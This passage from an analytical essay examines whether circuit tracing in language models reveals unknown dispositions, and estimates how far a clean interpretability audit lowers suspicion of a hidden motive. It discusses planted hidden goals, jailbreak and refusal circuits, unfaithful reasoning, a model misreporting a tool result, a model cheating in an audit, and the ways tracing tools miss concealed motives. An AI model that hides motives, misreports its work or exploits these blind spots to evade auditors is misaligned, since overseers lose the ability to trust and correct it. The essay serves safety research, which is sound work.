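A second list, in Anthropic's summary for general readers published the same day, suggests the opposite. It gives three examples of surprises: the rhyme, Haiku declining to answer by default, and Haiku recognising the dangerous request during the jailbreak well before it was able to stop. Two of the three concern natural dispositions. The paper itself describes the broad outline of the jailbreak as expected and counts only its details as surprising. The researchers' choice of major surprises evidently depended on which readers they were writing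 for.

Some of the surprises concern how dispositions work, but neither list includes a disposition that nobody knew about, which would matter more for safety. Anthropic had trained Haiku to refuse harmful requests and to avoid guessing, and Marks and colleagues had planted the reward-model motive. The cosine problem comes closest to revealing an unwanted natural disposition, but that result confirmed a guess and may not reflect sycophancy at all. In Mythos Preview, an active feature led Anthropic to an episode of unwanted behaviour, but that finding didn't involve a traced circuit.

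### Short prompts with one decisive word

The surprises may simply turn up where circuit tracing works, mostly on short prompts where the response depends on one decisive token and the model takes few internal steps.

Rhymes and sums are easy to trace within these limits because the prompt is short and everything of interest leads to one word or number. A concealed aim would be much harder to trace. It might influence an answer gradually over several paragraphs, and its main effect might be something the model leaves out, which a graph of active features wouldn't explain.

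The dispositions that the team did trace support this explanation, because each produced a convenient token to start from, such as the "I" of "I apologize" in a refusal or the "And" that opened the unrequested verse. Starting from such a token, the researchers also found something unexpected about the planted motive.

However, a suitable prompt doesn't guarantee a surprise. The medical prompt and the cosine problem also had a decisive token, and their graphs mostly confirmed what the team expected.

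### Dispositions the researchers already knew

The choice of cases may matter more than the method's limits, though the team did not study only harmless abilities. Anthropic describes the cases as simple tasks representative of "ten crucial model behaviors", and half of them involve topics safety researchers care about, namely invented facts, refusals, jailbreaks, false explanations and hidden goals.

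The team could study only dispositions it already knew about. To trace a refusal, a researcher picks a request that the model refuses. To trace a false explanation, the researcher sets a problem that the model can't solve and gives it an answer to aim for. The disposition is part of the experiment's design, so the graph can show how it works but not that it exists.

Prior knowledge doesn't always prevent surprises. The team also had a firm expectation about rhymes, and the graph showed it was wrong. Safety researchers may just have had better guesses about dispositions because they had studied them for longer. For example, earlier experiments on models' behaviour had already shown that written reasoning can be unfaithful, so a graph of unfaithful reasoning was less surprising.

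### Dispositions with a simple form

Dispositions might also be less surprising because they are simpler. To add two numbers, a model has to represent several quantities and combine them correctly. A disposition has to be available in many situations, and training may most easily produce one as a single signal that is nearly always on. The planted motive took roughly this form, since its feature was constantly active.

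Findings in other models fit this picture, including the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found behind refusal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's recognition that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

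A behaviour can be easy to control and still have a complicated mechanism. Injecting a single "green" feature redirected a whole line of verse, yet the planning behind the line surprised the team. Lindsey and colleagues cite newer work that describes refusal as a cone, or range of related directions, rather than a single direction. The jailbreak graph contained two competing ways of refusing, one beginning with "However" and one beginning directly with "I".

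A simple form can also be surprising in itself, as the constant activity of the planted motive was.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly right, but they predict different results if researchers compare abilities with dispositions under better conditions. Each entry below describes what should happen to the gap in surprises if that explanation accounts for the whole gap.

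| Comparison | Limits of the method | Choice of cases | Simpler dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked cases, all with short prompts and one decisive token | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Random prompts of every length, with predictions written down before tracing | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Random prompts matched for length and a decisive token, with written predictions | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap remains |

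The written predictions matter as much as the random sample, because without them researchers would again have to judge from memory whether a result had surprised them. Once the predictions were recorded, someone who didn't know which prompts they came from could score how far each graph departed from them.

If a gap remained after the last comparison, it would favour the idea that dispositions are simpler, but researchers would still need to test that idea directly. They could count how many features they must suppress to remove a behaviour, or plant dispositions of varying complexity and see whether the more complex ones produced more surprises.

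### What a clean result is worth

If auditors trace a model's circuits and find no hidden motive, how much this should reassure them depends on how often the method reveals such a motive when one exists. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden motive, so the initial suspicion about any one of them is 10%. A tool reveals the motive in a quarter of the models that have one and never reports a motive in the others. It exposes 25 models and gives the remaining 975 a clean result. Of those 975, 75 still have a motive, so the suspicion falls to

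75 / 975 ≈ 7.7%

In general, if *p* is the initial suspicion, *d* the chance that the tool reveals a motive that is present and *f* the chance of a false alarm, then

P(motive | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

How much it helps to test more prompts depends on why the tool fails. If each prompt gives an independent one-in-four chance of revealing a motive, the tool will miss that motive on all ten prompts only about 6% of the time. If the tool fails for the same reason every time, the nine prompts after the first add nothing. The middle column below assumes that the tool can't detect half of all motives on any prompt and detects each of the others on half of prompts, on average, so its chance on a single prompt is still one in four.

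| Clean prompts | Independent failures | Tool blind to half of all motives | Same result on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Circuit tracing probably belongs nearer the right side of this table than the left. It will miss a motive on every prompt if the transcoder has no feature for that motive, if the graph leaves out the relevant attention, or if a cross-layer transcoder has learned to skip the step where the motive enters the computation.

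False alarms weaken the evidence from both clean and positive results. If the tool also wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent models, one clean result would leave the suspicion at 8.1%, and one positive result would raise it to only about 36%. False alarms are a real risk, since features for deception were active when Opus 4.6 misreported the result of a tool call, although the graph pointed to an innocent cause.

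The detection rate of one in four matches the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, but that share doesn't measure how often the method reveals motives. The true rate could be much lower for a motive that appears only in long conversations. We can't estimate the rate from the circuit study of the planted motive either, because that study was not blind.

### How researchers interpret clean results

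Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They consider how their method might contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They write that finding no problem would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that they had missed a problem. They acknowledge that catching a problem can be a matter of luck, but they think that work on the method's known limitations can fix this.

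Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a more ambitious hope. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He writes that if they could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has. This would require a detection rate close to 100%. At 95%, with no false alarms, a single clean result would lower a 10% suspicion of a problem to about 0.6%. The Haiku study was far from this goal, since the team only partly explained a jailbreak it already had.

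In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research approaches, including interpretability and tests of behaviour, will produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of superintelligent systems. Two of his reasons apply directly to clean results. Interpretability researchers usually have no known correct answer to compare their findings with, and proving that a model is not deceptive is harder than finding an example of deception. Without known answers, nobody can estimate *d* or say exactly how much weight a clean result should have.

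Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards. The table supports this, because two tools that fail for different reasons are closer to its column for independent failures than one tool applied twice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he wanted researchers to use interpretability to study worrying behaviour in models and find out whether people should be concerned. He also praised probes as a simple technique that works. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

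A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that researchers who found a deceptive model could convince other people that it was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. This is a reason to follow up any suspicious circuit with an experiment that changes what the model does.

Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how high the detection rate could eventually become. No one cited here thinks the 2025 method can show that a model is safe.

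### Describing graphs automatically

To get a less selected sample, researchers would have to read far more graphs, and each one takes a person one to two hours. Two projects from 2026 gave most of this work to language models.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. For each neuron, it calculates an attribution profile, which lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output.

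A program then groups neurons with similar profiles. If *a* is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and *b* the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects might have a = 0.9 and b = 0. Their simple average would be 0.45, but this formula gives 0, which helps keep them in separate groups. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from the description alone. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

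On the Dallas question, this process recovered recognisable groups without human labelling. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

The researchers also applied it to a known safety failure. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice in response to a prompt in which a hurried user calls its earlier advice "ridiculous" and asks about some leftover pills. Without intervention, 28% of its answers were harmful. Switching off a group that responds to "pills" and redirects the model towards safety raised the harmful share to 88%, though 21% of the answers were then incoherent, compared with 5% before. Another group responds to the word "ridiculous". Doubling its activity raised the harmful share to 90%, and switching it off lowered the share to 12%.

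Few people would have guessed that an irritated remark mattered so much in a naturally occurring failure with safety consequences. Arora and colleagues tested the remark's role by intervention, so surprises about a mechanism's form aren't limited to harmless abilities. However, an earlier project had already found the failure and written more than 150 variants of the prompt. As with the Haiku dispositions, the tracing explained a behaviour that people already knew about.

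### An open-ended search

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, came closer to searching without a target. They used Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each feature and group the features into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one.

They first tested the process on 100 questions about capitals, half of which required the model to identify an American state and half a country. The process found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. GPT-5 mini missed relevant features in two of the other three, and pruning had removed all the relevant features in the third. Suppressing the supernodes generally made the correct capital less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

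For the open-ended search, they took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and annotated a graph for each one's next word. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then scored every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- a hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning
- parallel or competing computations
- abstraction beyond the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not have predicted
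- any other interesting structure

The researchers used these scores to select ten graphs for human review and found two interesting. One came from the passage "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the passage doesn't mention water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The other came from a passage about a film that had won an Academy Award for "Best", and it contained separate supernodes for several possible award categories.

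Both findings concern harmless abilities, and neither is a large surprise. The river case is also weak evidence of planning. Gemma may have inferred that the highway follows a river and chosen "Fork" because branches of rivers often have that name, without preparing to write "River" later. To distinguish this from planning, the researchers would have to suppress the river features and see how the whole phrase changes. They report no such test.

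The yield of two graphs in 1,000 doesn't measure how rare surprises are, because nobody read 990 of them. A person could estimate how many surprises the judge missed by reviewing a random sample of the rejected graphs. The judge's instructions cite the Haiku findings as examples of what to look for, including hidden steps such as Texas and the planning of several candidate words, so it is unsurprising that the search returned a possible plan and a set of competing candidates. A mechanism unlike any in the earlier paper might have scored lower.

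The process can also miss mechanisms. GPT-5 mini receives descriptions of the features but not their layers, their positions in the text or the arrows between them. When Patel and colleagues tried the process on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found, so the process could easily have missed one of the main surprises in Haiku.

This search also had almost no chance of finding an unwanted disposition, because encyclopedia passages contain no user to flatter or request to refuse. The researchers kept only passages where Gemma's most likely next word was correct, which removed errors that false reasoning might have caused. They also excluded predictable words and function words, leaving short prompts with one meaningful next word, which suit the method best. The sample is much less selected than Anthropic's, but it consists of factual sentences.

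A comparable search for dispositions would start from conversations with an assistant, including ones where the model makes mistakes or has a reason to mislead the user. The researchers would need a fixed rule for choosing which words to trace, because choosing by eye would reintroduce the original selection problem. At 60 cents a graph, annotating 1,000 dense graphs would cost about $600. Interventions and human review would cost much more, and the method would first have to handle longer texts and explain where the model attends. Automation also wouldn't ensure that anyone recognised what a graph contained. In *AuditBench*, the agent saw relevant features but never discovered that the model was cheating.
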